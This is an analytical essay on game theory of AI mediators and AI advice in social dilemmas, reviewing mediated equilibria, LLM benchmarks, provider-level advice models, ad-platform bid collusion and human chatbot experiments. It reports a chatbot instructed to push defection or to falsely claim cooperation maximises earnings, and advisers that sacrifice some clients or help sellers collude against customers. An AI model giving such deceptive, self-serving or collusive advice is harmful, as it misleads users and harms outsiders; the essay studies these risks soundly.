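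A mediated equilibrium is a rule for the mediator that makes it a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game for everyone to delegate. It is a strong mediated equilibrium if no group of players can leave together and all do better. This test is more demanding with three or more players, because two partners may gain by leaving together even if neither would gain by leaving alone. No outcome of the original dilemma passes it. Mutual defection fails because Anna and Ben would both gain by switching together, and mutual cooperation fails because either would gain by switching alone. With the mediator, mutual delegation passes because Anna and Ben cannot both get more than 5.

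Unlike a source of correlated advice, this mediator makes Anna's move for her once she has signed, and if she doesn't sign, it makes a different move for Ben.

Unlike advice in turn, the mediator also works however large the temptation to defect is. If Ben has delegated and Anna stays out, she gets 2, even if the payoff to a lone defector is 12 or 1,000, because Ben never cooperates alone.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report two further results from Monderer and Tennenholtz. A mediator needs no input from players beyond their decision to delegate. And in symmetric games, where every player is in the same position, there is always a mediator that maximizes joint welfare while giving every player a reason to delegate.

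Players can also keep more control over their moves. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each player names the move she would make on her own and says whether the mediator may change it. If both name defection and both allow a change, the mediator makes both cooperate. Otherwise the dilemma's payoffs stay the same. Naming defection and allowing the change is therefore a safe choice for either player, and if both make it, they get the cooperative payoffs.

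### Programs that read each other

Players can get the same result without a mediator if each submits a computer program that can read the other's code. The simplest example, in Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), is a program that compares the other player's program with its own text, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If Anna and Ben both submit it, they both cooperate. If Anna submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 2. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

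The identity test serves the same purpose as the mediator's list of clients. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that the test is fragile because the two programs have to match exactly. Two charitable funds run by different AI systems would probably have different code even if both wanted to cooperate. A more robust program cooperates with 1% probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a 1% chance of ending the chain in cooperation. The chain therefore eventually ends, and the cooperation is copied all the way back. Against this program, a player who always defects in the standard matrix gets an average of $0.01 \times 7 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.05$.

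With these programs, players have to trust that the code they are shown is the code that will run, instead of trusting a mediator. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce not only mutual cooperation but any payoffs that the players' strategies can generate, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the standard matrix that minimum is 2. Anna and Ben could therefore be in equilibrium with programs that make Ben always cooperate and Anna cooperate only 30% of the time, which gives her 6.4 and him 2.2 on average.

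A mediator could use the same lopsided rule, and Ben would still delegate to it if his only alternative was mutual defection. Joint welfare would more than double, from 4 to 8.6, with almost all of the gain going to Anna. Making delegation worthwhile for everyone therefore does little to make it fair, since fairness depends on who writes the rule.

### Mediators that learn, and language models that write them

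Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediators follow fixed rules. Ivanov and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a mediator alongside the players. Each player learned from its own payoffs, and the mediator learned to maximise the total payoff of the players who delegated to it. In their version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 2, mutual defection gave each 0, and exploitation gave the defector 7 and the cooperator −5. Without the mediator, the players cooperated less than 1% of the time. With it, each delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator cooperated about 98% of the time when both had delegated and about 1% when only one had. Advice in turn would have failed here, since a player gains 5 by defecting and loses only 2 if cooperation breaks down.

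With more players, a mediator that simply maximised its clients' total let one player free-ride on the others. Ivanov and colleagues gave each of three players one unit to keep or put into a common pot, which the game doubled and split equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. The mediator learned to contribute for its clients whenever at least two had delegated. When only two delegate, they gain 1/3 each, while the player who stays out gains 4/3, more than the 1 she would get by joining. As a result, one player stayed out.

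The researchers then constrained the mediator's training so that clients should do at least as well as they would outside, and outsiders no better than they would inside. With three players, the best rule that meets these constraints contributes only 75% of the time when one player stays outside, which reduces the outsider's gain to exactly 1. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. On a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody does), payoffs rose from 0.65 with the unconstrained mediator to 0.89. With ten players, where almost nobody had gained from the unconstrained mediator, payoffs rose from nearly 0 to 0.83.

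A simpler rule is to contribute only if everyone delegates. That deters free-riders completely, but a single holdout or mistake makes the whole group lose its gains. With 25 players the rule seems unlikely to work, and an adviser that serves only part of a market would never contribute.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested whether a mediator would sacrifice one client for another. They added a move to the dilemma that gives the first player 5 and the second player 0, a higher total than the 2 each from mutual cooperation. The unconstrained mediator chose this move for the second player, who then stopped delegating, and both players ended up with the 1 each that mutual defection pays. This fits Kokotajlo's prediction that users will abandon an app that predictably sacrifices them. But the constrained mediator still sacrificed the second player about 40% of the time, and he kept delegating. At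 that rate, he averages about 1.2 and the first player about 3.2. The second player's threat to leave ensured only that he did no worse than he would have without a mediator.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested language models as the players. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. In the mediated version, each model proposed a rule for the mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2, the models averaged 1.10 without any mechanism and 1.83 with a mediator. Across all four games, the models got about 70% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation with a mediator, compared with 7% without any mechanism.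 They got 59% of the way with repeated play against the same partner and 80% with contracts for payments between players.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models earned more. Without a mechanism, the average payoff in the dilemma fell to 1.00 as defectors drove out the few cooperators. With mediators, it rose to 2.00. Before this switching, most of the shortfall came from weak players. GPT-4o averaged only 1.31 in the mediated dilemma, and it sometimes identified delegating as dominant but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Competitive pressure therefore seems to favour cooperation when a mediator is available, although it destroys cooperation in the plain dilemma.

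The models were also fairly good at writing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trusting an investment partner, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegation a Nash equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Each match-up ran only three times, so the aggregate figures are more reliable than those for any single pairing. The models also had exact information about what the mediator would do, which people dealing with a commercial AI product usually lack.

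### Trust, rivals and the equilibrium that remains

Anna's reason to delegate depends on the mediator following its announced rule. Suppose she suspects that it secretly works for Ben and will make her cooperate while he defects. If she is sure that Ben has delegated, she should still sign up unless she puts the chance of betrayal above 75%, because the honest outcome is so much better than 2. But if she thinks Ben has only a 10% chance of delegating and will otherwise defect, a 23% chance of betrayal is enough to keep her away. Distrust of the mediator does the most damage when few people use it, as with any new service.

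Mutual defection remains a Nash equilibrium under both mechanisms. If Ben is going to defect whatever happens, Anna can't gain by delegating or by following advice. But she loses nothing by delegating to an honest mediator, so even a slight chance that Ben will delegate too is reason enough to do it. Following advice given in turn is riskier. If she obeys and Ben ignores his advice and defects, she gets 1 when she moves first and 2 when she moves second, an average of 1.5 instead of the 2 she would get by defecting. She should therefore obey only if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to obey too.

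With rival mediators, the players also have to coordinate on which one to use. Like users of competing apps, Anna and Ben get only 2 each if they sign with different mediators. Either could fix this by joining the other's mediator, but if both switch at once, they end up with different mediators again. Tewolde and colleagues had their models vote on a single mediator because offering all the proposals at once would have created this coordination problem. A vote is harder to arrange when one mediator favours Anna and the other favours Ben, since each would rather use the one that favours them.

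The mediators could instead take account of each other, as programs that read each other's code do. But conditional promises don't always lead to exactly one outcome. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Similarly, in the dilemma, if one player promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome keeps both promises. If both promise to match, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting.

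None of these safeguards is designed to protect outsiders. The mediator in Ivanov and colleagues' experiments maximises its clients' payoffs, and Monderer and Tennenholtz seek stability against groups of players. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' four dilemmas, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Without a mechanism, the models averaged a payoff of 2.19, close to the 2 that each seller gets when both charge the lowest price. Mediators raised the average to 4.00, and after selection it reached 5.00, the payoff when both charge the maximum. The benchmark scores this as full cooperation, although real customers would pay the highest possible price.

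## A few AI providers guiding a whole population

A mediator knows who has signed up with it, so it can have its clients cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. A company that advises millions of people in private usually can't do this, because it doesn't know whether the other party is also a client. Shaki and colleagues ask what such a company would advise if it and a few rivals each wanted the best total result for their own clients.

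### The game between providers

In the model, a very large population plays an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in many separate matches at once. The game has a fixed number of roles, such as claimant and defendant in a lawsuit. Each client has one role and one provider, and meets opponents at random. A provider's client share in a role is the fraction of people in that role whom it advises. Everyone knows the shares, but no client or provider knows who advises the other side in a given match.

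Each provider chooses what to tell its clients to do in each role, and the clients always comply. A provider's payoff is the sum of its clients' payoffs. Because clients of different providers play each other, each provider's best instructions depend on what the others advise, so the providers are also playing a game among themselves.

Anna could not affect Ben's move by changing hers, but a provider that advises them both can change how each plays by changing its advice. Because this effect is causal, the provider can consider it without taking a side in the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

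But in a single round, the provider has this power only if it serves both sides of the same interaction. Suppose one company advises every claimant and another advises every defendant, and the lawsuits are prisoner's dilemmas. Each company has a monopoly on its side, but its clients never face each other. If the claimants' company told its clients to settle in good faith, the defendants would not change how they play, so it advises defection, which is what a claimant acting alone would choose. Shaki and colleagues prove that in any game, if every provider serves only one role, the outcomes of the providers' game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.

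Conflict-of-interest rules generally bar lawyers from representing both sides of a dispute. A similar rule for AI companies would prevent parties from cooperating through a shared adviser. This would protect customers when the parties are rival sellers.

### When cooperation is the best advice

In the main example, mutual cooperation gives each player −2 and mutual defection gives each −4. A lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector gets 0. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and a second advises the other 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. Their clients' average payoffs are

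$$\text{large: } 0.9(-2) + 0.1(-5) = -2.3, \qquad \text{small: } 0.9(0) + 0.1(-4) = -0.4.$$

Everyone does better than the −4 they would get without advice, but the small provider's clients do best because they mostly meet cooperators and exploit them.

To find how large a provider must be before it advises cooperation, let its share be $p$ in each role and suppose that its rival advises defection. It can tell all its clients to cooperate or all of them to defect. It can also split them, telling those in one role to cooperate and those in the other to defect. Its clients then average

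$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cooperate:}\quad & -2p - 5(1-p) = 3p - 5\\
\text{defect:}\quad & -4\\
\text{split:}\quad & \tfrac12\big[-5 - 4(1-p)\big] = 2p - 4.5
\end{aligned}$$

Under the split instruction, the clients who cooperate always meet a defector and get −5. Those who defect get 0 when they meet one of the provider's own cooperators and −4 when they meet one of the rival's clients.

| Client share | Cooperate | Defect | Split |
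|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.4 | **−4.0** | −4.1 |
| 40% | −3.8 | −4.0 | **−3.7** |
| 60% | **−3.2** | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| 90% | **−2.3** | −4.0 | −2.7 |

Cooperation beats defection once the provider has a third of the clients, but the split is the best advice between a quarter and a half, and cooperation is best only above one half. In the standard matrix, cooperation becomes the best advice at one third. The split gives half of the provider's clients −5, which is worse than having no adviser. The provider accepts this because its other clients gain more than these clients lose. Kokotajlo expected users to abandon an app that did this to them, but in this model they can't leave.

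The small provider's best advice also depends on its size. If the large provider advises cooperation, the small provider does best by advising defection until it has 40% of the clients, after which the split is better. The combination in the example is therefore an equilibrium only if the large provider has at least 60% of the clients.

With these payoffs, two providers can't both advise cooperation in equilibrium. If its rival's clients all cooperate, a provider needs two-thirds of the market before it prefers cooperation to the split, and two providers can't both have that much. When they are equal in size, one equilibrium is for both to sacrifice the same role, so that half the population gets −5 and the other half gets 0. With the standard matrix, however, two providers with exactly half the clients each can both advise cooperation in equilibrium.

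Universal defection remains an equilibrium only if no provider has more than a quarter of the clients. Many small providers would therefore leave the dilemma unchanged.

### When size helps

The large provider's clients did worse than the small one's. Shaki and colleagues prove that this happens in every prisoner's dilemma of this form once the large provider's share is big enough, though in other games a larger share is an advantage.

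In their majority game, three players each choose 0 or 1, and those who choose the more popular number divide a prize of 100. With shares of 90% and 10% again, each provider tosses a coin to pick one number and tells all its clients to choose it. If the two coins agree, everyone gets 33.3. If they disagree, the small provider's clients are usually in the minority and average 9.3, while the large provider's clients average 36. Overall, the large provider's clients average about 34.7 and the small provider's about 21.3. The large provider gains when the numbers differ and the small one gains when they match, so either would lose out if the other could predict its choice. Because the prize is always 100, any gain for the large provider's clients comes from the small provider's clients.

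A third game favours a provider of intermediate size. Ten players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and players share a prize of 100 if exactly four people chose their number. If two groups of four form, all eight players share the prize. The large provider advises five players, the medium one four and the small one one. The medium provider gives all four of its clients the same number. The large provider gives one number to four of its clients and a different number to the fifth, because a group of five would win nothing. The clients' average payoffs are 9.998 for the large provider, 12.25 for the medium one and 0 for the small one.

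These averages don't show that the disadvantage of a large provider's size falls on one client. The large provider's total is slightly higher than the medium provider's, at 49.99 against 49. Four of its five clients average about 12.5, more than any of the medium provider's clients, and the fifth never wins anything.

### Finding out which provider cheated

The results so far are for a single round. If the providers expect to advise on the same game repeatedly, they can also reward and punish each other. Under what game theorists call a "folk theorem", patient players can sustain almost any payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Universal cooperation meets this condition in the 90/10 dilemma because it gives everyone −2, while a hostile rival could hold the large provider's clients to −2.3 and the small provider's to −4. The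 small provider would rather keep exploiting the large one's clients for −0.4, but the threat of −4 in later rounds can deter it.

Threats like this require the providers to know who cheated, but the providers see only how people played, not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a heist. Investigators question a planner, a burglar and a driver, and each suspect accuses one of the other two. If each suspect receives one accusation, the investigators release all three and everyone gets 0. If two suspects accuse the third, the third gets −2.1 and the other two get 1 each.

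Three providers advise the suspects in many such cases. Each has 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the others. They could agree that planners will accuse burglars, burglars will accuse drivers and drivers will accuse planners, which gives everyone 0. In a single round this agreement would not hold, because the provider with most of the planners could tell them to accuse the driver, whom the burglar is already accusing, and those planners would get 1 each. With repeated play, the other two providers could punish that provider by telling their burglars and drivers to accuse the planner, which would hold its total to −0.59 or less.

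Suppose 1% of burglars accuse the planner when they should have accused the driver. All three providers advise some burglars, so any of them could be responsible. If the others punished the wrong provider, honest providers would have little reason to keep to the agreement.

The solution is to review one provider at a time and have it run random tests. At moments that only it knows, the provider under review tells all its clients in each role to take one randomly chosen action, even though this departs from the agreement. The other providers know what share of each role it advises, so they know the largest disturbance it could cause alone. For example, the planners' provider advises 10% of burglars, so if 11% of burglars accuse the planner while that provider is under review, another provider must also have deviated. The providers then clear the one under review and move on to the next.

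Because a provider can't predict the tests, one that often cheats during someone else's review will eventually do so at the same time as a test. If the provider under review is the one cheating, the disturbance never exceeds what it could have caused alone, so the others don't clear it and instead count how often play departs from the plan. In the proof, they punish the provider for a fixed period if departures are more than three times as frequent as the agreed tests. With tests in 5% of rounds, for example, punishment would begin if play departed from the plan in more than 15% of rounds.

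This doesn't catch every deviation, but the providers can make the possible gain from cheating as small as they like by testing rarely and reviewing for long enough. They must also care about the distant future almost as much as the present. The theorem proves that such an arrangement exists, but not that real companies would find it or keep to it. Providers that advise rival sellers could also use these threats to keep prices high.

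### Obedience and the provider's aim

In the 90/10 dilemma, a client of the large provider who ignores its advice gets −0.4 on average instead of −2.3. Shaki and colleagues assume that clients comply, citing evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement and interests. In one study, participants agreed with ChatGPT's incorrect answer in 9 of 13 cases. But someone who accepts a wrong answer usually doesn't know it is wrong, whereas a client in a dilemma can often see what she would gain by defecting. The assumption is more plausible for software agents with little independent reasoning, which Shaki and colleagues also mention as clients.

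Advice to cooperate can harm the clients who follow it if too few others do. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the large provider's clients cooperate as advised and the rest defect. Those who cooperate average $2.7c - 5$, and those who defect average $3.6c - 4$. If half cooperate, the averages are −3.65 and −2.2. If fewer than about 37% cooperate, they average less than the −4 they would have got if everyone had defected. The provider would still advise cooperation, because the defecting clients gain enough from the cooperation of the others to raise its clients' total.

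The other large assumption is that providers try to maximise that total. Shaki and colleagues accept that today's systems mostly aim to give each user a useful answer, but suggest that training on users' approval could produce a wider aim, partly because pricing algorithms have learned collusive strategies that nobody programmed into them.

This part of the argument seems weak, because approval comes from individual users. A client whom the large provider told to defect would be 1.9 points better off and would presumably rate the advice more highly. Ordinary product testing has the same bias. If the provider told a random 5% of its clients to defect, they would average about −0.6 and the others about −2.4, so the test would look like a success. But if the provider then told everyone to defect, they would all get −4. The Kimi experiment had the same flaw, since its scoring rewarded answers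 that did well against the model's other answers. A company could avoid the mistake by comparing whole markets or by training for its users' joint result.

Using the same model on both sides doesn't by itself make the advisers aim for a good joint outcome. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), two language-model agents typically defect in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but begin to cooperate as the score describing their similarity rises. An adviser in a private conversation normally has no such score, because it has no information about what is advising the other side.

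### If clients can switch

Shaki and colleagues keep each provider's share of clients fixed and leave switching between providers to future work. Their example suggests that switching would matter a great deal. When the large provider advises cooperation and the small one advises defection, the small provider's clients have payoffs that are higher by $1 + p$, where $p$ is the large provider's share. This gap shrinks as clients move to the small provider, but it never falls below 1.

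If enough people leave the large provider for the small one that the large provider's share falls from 90% to 60%, its remaining clients average −3.2 instead of −2.3, and the small provider's clients average −1.6 instead of −0.4. The people who moved gain, since they used to average −2.3, but everyone else loses, and the population average falls from −2.11 to −2.56. If the share falls further, the old combination of advice is no longer an equilibrium. Both providers might then sacrifice the same role. Clients would have no reason to switch between the two, but those getting −5 could still do better with a new provider that told them to defect.

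The opposite happened in Kokotajlo's app store, where users converged on OpenBot because it could recognise its own users. In the majority game, clients would move to the large provider and make it even larger. So switching can break up a dominant adviser or entrench it, depending on the game.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* reaches a similar result for a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators. Each person visibly picks either an AI that can only cooperate or one that leaves its user free to defect. In the paper's numerical example, conditional cooperators can cooperate without AI only if they make up at least half the population. When the cooperating AI is available, some of them adopt it and cooperate once they make up more than a sixth of the population. But selfish people exploit the AI's users and earn more. If the more successful disposition spreads,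 the share of conditional cooperators falls towards a sixth and use of the AI falls to zero.

As a remedy, the paper also proposes letting people refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI that person uses. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the cooperating AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't, so even selfish people adopt it. There are other equilibria in which selfish people do better. Clients in Shaki and colleagues' model could use this remedy only if they could learn who advises the other side.

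Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users switching between AI models, using strategies that real models wrote. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in three repeated social dilemmas, telling each model to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one of the two attitudes. After each set of games, every user was compared with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. They ran the simulation 100 times, with 2,000 of these steps in each run.

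When users played in groups of 64, the selfish attitude took over in all three games. Joint welfare, on a scale from 0% for the lowest possible to 100% for the highest, was 4% for contributing to a public good, 23% for preventing a shared disaster and 15% for harvesting a common resource. Groups of four did better, at 65%, 57% and 91% respectively. Some small groups consist entirely of public-spirited users by chance, and in two of the games their success gave others a reason to copy them.

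In the large groups, one model ended up with most of the users. GPT-5.4 Mini had 73% of them in the public-good game and 87% in the disaster game, mostly with the selfish attitude, and welfare was still poor. Each of its strategies served one user, and nothing in the simulation gave the model the aim of raising its users' total payoff. A large share of users does not produce cooperation unless the provider also has the aim that Shaki and colleagues assume. The simulation left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which might slow the decline.

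A change in providers' market shares could also alter how often people cooperate, even if no provider changes its model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, across 38 games, models from different providers have become more alike in competitive play but less alike in cooperation.

### How concentrated AI advice is

Estimates of the largest provider's share differ widely. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT had over 81% of the web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. Measured by users, ChatGPT had 46.4% in May, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower data cited in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*.

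The chance that two parties share an adviser depends on whether market share is measured by users or by sessions. If each party picks one chatbot independently, they pick the same one about 30% of the time, based on the May user shares. If ChatGPT's 81% share of sessions better reflects their choices, the chance is at least 66%.

Even these figures overstate a provider's share of the players, because people who use no AI are in the game too. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). If all of them asked it about a dispute and everyone else defected, ChatGPT's share would be large enough for it to advise cooperation in the standard matrix, which requires a third, but not with Shaki and colleagues' payoffs, which require half. The real share must be smaller, since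 many people who have used ChatGPT won't consult it about any given dispute.

People also do not stay with one provider. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The shares of adults who have tried each of the seven chatbots in the Pew survey add up to 116%, while Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) includes a report that nearly half of adults use chatbots. Users have therefore tried more than two each on average. A client who asks two advisers can follow whichever one recommends what she already wanted to do.

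The market is still concentrated in a few companies. Tech Newsday reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude account for 89% of the time people spend in AI assistant apps. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* found, using web traffic from 37 countries, that people who visit other chatbots almost always visit one of these three as well. It is therefore reasonable to model a population as guided by a handful of providers, although the OECD data leave out apps and AI built into other products.

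Uncertainty about shares would also make it harder for providers to police each other. A reviewer has to know how much disturbance a provider could cause alone, and a provider with an 81% share could cause a very different amount from one with 46%. Shaki and colleagues say that their theorem extends to uncertain shares, but only if all the providers agree on how likely the possible shares are.

### Platforms that bid for rival advertisers

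Online advertising fits the model better than chatbots do. Advertisers set their budgets, target audiences and goals. The platform that bids for them then decides which campaign to enter for each slot and how much to offer. According to Shaki and colleagues, most buying passes through a small number of these platforms, and a platform may handle hundreds of billions of auctions a day. The platform places the bids itself, so it doesn't depend on advertisers to follow its advice. But unlike the providers in the model, a platform can see when two of its clients want the same slot.

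A simple auction shows what the platform could do with this information. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Two of the platform's clients value an ad slot at $5 and $4, and an advertiser outside the platform values it at $1. If all three bid what the slot is worth to them, the first client wins and pays $4. If the platform holds back the second client's bid, the first client pays $1, and the website selling the slot earns $3 less.

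The second client would have lost the auction anyway, so it has no reason to object. This makes the scheme more stable than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The platform doesn't need to punish anyone or hide what it is doing from its clients.

When several slots are for sale, a client whose bid is held back may lose a slot it would have won, and the platform may have to compensate the client. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (2022) describes an earlier study of this problem by Lorenzon, in which one agency bids for all three advertisers competing for two slots. The agency can keep their collusion stable by dividing the gains equally among them.

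Websites can partly protect themselves by their choice of auction. Decarolis and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarises, compared two formats when an agency bids for several clients but cannot move money between them. In the generalised second-price auction, each winner pays the next bid below its own. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the other bidders get. In simple settings with such an agency, the generalised second-price auction brings in less revenue and is worse at giving slots to the advertisers who value them most.

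## A laboratory test: one chatbot, both players

The large provider in Shaki and colleagues' model gets people to cooperate only because its clients comply. In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) used the standard matrix to test whether real people comply. They recruited 500 Americans online, and each played once against another participant for points worth 10 pence each. Before playing, 400 could spend four minutes chatting with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the other 100 had no chatbot.

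The experimenters instructed the chatbot to promote cooperation to half its users and defection to the other half. When one participant asked for the best strategy, the cooperative version recommended cooperating because this "ensures they maximize their potential earnings". This claim is false because defection dominates. The other version recommended defection as beneficial "regardless of the scenario", which is roughly the dominance argument.

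Everyone with a chatbot knew that the other player had access to the same one. Half of them also knew which choice it promoted, and that the other player knew this too. Aharon and colleagues expected the uninformed half to follow the advice and to expect the other player to do the same. They expected the informed half to see the chatbot as manipulative and ignore it.

### Telling players about the bias

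Aharon and colleagues presented their results in conference slides, which report regressions instead of cooperation rates. The main regression has one coefficient per group and no other variables, so the rates can be calculated from it exactly. For example, the coefficients for informed players with the defection chatbot add up to −1.046, which gives a cooperation rate of $1/(1+e^{1.046})$, or 26%. A second regression covers only people who asked for advice and got the recommendation their chatbot was supposed to give. Its coefficients and standard errors are enough to calculate how many people that was and how many of them cooperated.

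| Group (about 100 people each) | Cooperated | Among those who got the recommendation | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 79% | – | – |
| Promotes cooperation, uninformed | 79% | 43 of 48 | 36 of 52 |
| Promotes cooperation, informed | 90% | 63 of 68 | 27 of 32 |
| Promotes defection, uninformed | 54% | 22 of 61 | 32 of 39 |
| Promotes defection, informed | 26% | 18 of 67 | 8 of 33 |

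Among uninformed participants, the defection chatbot cut cooperation by 25 percentage points and the cooperation chatbot made no difference. This may be partly because people were already cooperative without the cooperation chatbot. Aharon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same payoffs in which only 50.6% cooperated, so a chatbot might help more in groups that start out less cooperative.

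The prediction about the informed players was badly wrong. The chatbot influenced them whether it favoured cooperation or defection, and more strongly than it influenced the uninformed players. If people play against others in their own group, these rates give an average of 4.5 points without a chatbot, 3.9 with a defection chatbot whose bias is secret, and 3.0 when both players know about the bias. Disclosure, a common remedy for biased advice, thus made the players' joint result worse with the defection chatbot. With the cooperation chatbot, disclosure raised the average to 4.8. Rival sellers who know they share an adviser that favours high prices might benefit in the same way, at their customers' expense.

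### Wants and expectations

Advice could have changed these choices by persuading a player that one option was fairer or more profitable. It could also have changed what she expected the other player to do, which would matter if she was a conditional cooperator.

The last two columns of the table help to separate these explanations. Among uninformed players with the defection chatbot, 36% of those who got the recommendation cooperated, compared with 82% of those who didn't, which is about the rate without a chatbot. So the recommendation itself seems to have mattered. Among informed players, it made almost no difference (27% and 24%). An informed player who never asked for advice still knew that the other player's chatbot was promoting defection, and this alone was a reason to expect the other player to defect.

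This is suggestive, but people chose whether to ask, and some subgroups are small. Informed players may also have taken the chatbot's bias as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

The chatbot did change expectations in the direction it was promoting, among both informed and uninformed people. But the experimenters asked about expectations after the choice, so some people may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had done. In a January 2024 plan, Aharon and colleagues intended to compare the choices of people with the same expectations, which would have been a better test. In the results they presented, they treated choices and expectations separately.

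Other evidence makes the expectations explanation plausible. Aharon and colleagues' participants said they would probably cooperate with a cooperator and probably not with a defector, although their pay did not depend on these answers. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a prisoner's dilemma in which nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. Far fewer expected cooperation but defected.

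Neither explanation makes cooperation an equilibrium of the standard matrix. Suppose Anna thinks Ben will cooperate with probability $c$. She expects $1 + 4c$ points from cooperating and $2 + 5c$ from defecting, so defecting gains her $1 + c$. If a chatbot raises $c$ from 0.79 to 0.90, this gain rises from 1.79 to 1.90, so if Anna cares only about points, she has more reason to defect.

If the chatbot instead makes Anna want to cooperate, it has either changed her payoffs or misled her about them. A false claim about her earnings stops working once she checks the payoff table.

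Cooperation can be an equilibrium between people whose payoffs already differ from the game's points. Suppose exploiting a cooperator feels as bad to Anna as losing 3 points. Defecting is then worth $2 + 2c$ to her, and she prefers to cooperate if $c$ is above one half. Two people like Anna have one equilibrium in which both are certain to cooperate and another in which both are certain to defect. A shared adviser can move them from one to the other by changing what they expect. This would explain why disclosure strengthened the effects of both chatbots, and it doesn't contradict the obedience proof.

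The stakes were also tiny. A cooperator gave up at most 20 pence. People may accept that loss to feel decent, but we can infer little from it about Anna and Ben's business.

### Recommendations that players learn to ignore

In a one-off game, players have no chance to find out that advice is costing them money. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, gave players that chance by having them play Chicken repeatedly. Their 192 participants, mostly students, each played 40 rounds against changing opponents and got private recommendations in 20 of them. Each player earned 7 points if both cooperated and none if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 9 points and the cooperator 3. Two rounds counted for payment, at a dollar a point.

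The players knew the rule that generated their recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich compared four rules:

| Rule | How often it draws each outcome | Average payoff if all obey | Followed, all rounds | Followed, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) 1/3 each | 6.33 | 73% | 76% |
| Nash | (C,D) and (D,C) 1/2 each | 6.00 | 67% | 70% |
| Bad | (C,D) and (D,C) 40% each, (D,D) 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 53% |
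| Very good | (C,C) 80%, (C,D) and (D,C) 10% each | 6.80 | 60% | 51% |

The first three rules are correlated equilibria. The "very good" rule is not, although it would pay the most if everyone obeyed. A player who hears "cooperate" under this rule knows there is an 8/9 chance that the other player heard the same. On average, obeying gives her 6.56 and defecting gives her 8.

At first, players followed about three-quarters of the "very good" rule's recommendations to cooperate. By the last five rounds they followed 54%, slightly below the 59% cooperation rate in rounds without recommendations. Of the four rules, this one is the closest to a chatbot that tells both sides of a dilemma to cooperate. The decline suggests that the 90% Aharon and colleagues found might have fallen if people had played repeatedly, although bare recommendations are easier to ignore than a chatbot that argues for them.

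People followed the "bad" rule only slightly more than half the time. Each player should follow it if the other does, but it earns them less than the 5.4 they would average in the mixed equilibrium without advice. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow recommendations when these both form a correlated equilibrium and improve on the available Nash equilibria.

Even good advice had little effect. Both players followed the "good" rule in only 53% of pairs, and the average payoff was 5.44, compared with 5.39 in rounds without recommendations. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, attributed a similar reluctance to doubts about the other player. Their participants did follow recommendations when they played robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings, so concern for the other person's payoff did not explain the reluctance.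 In the dilemma, the same reassurance would backfire with selfish players, because a player who is sure the opponent will obey an instruction to cooperate can earn 7 by defecting.

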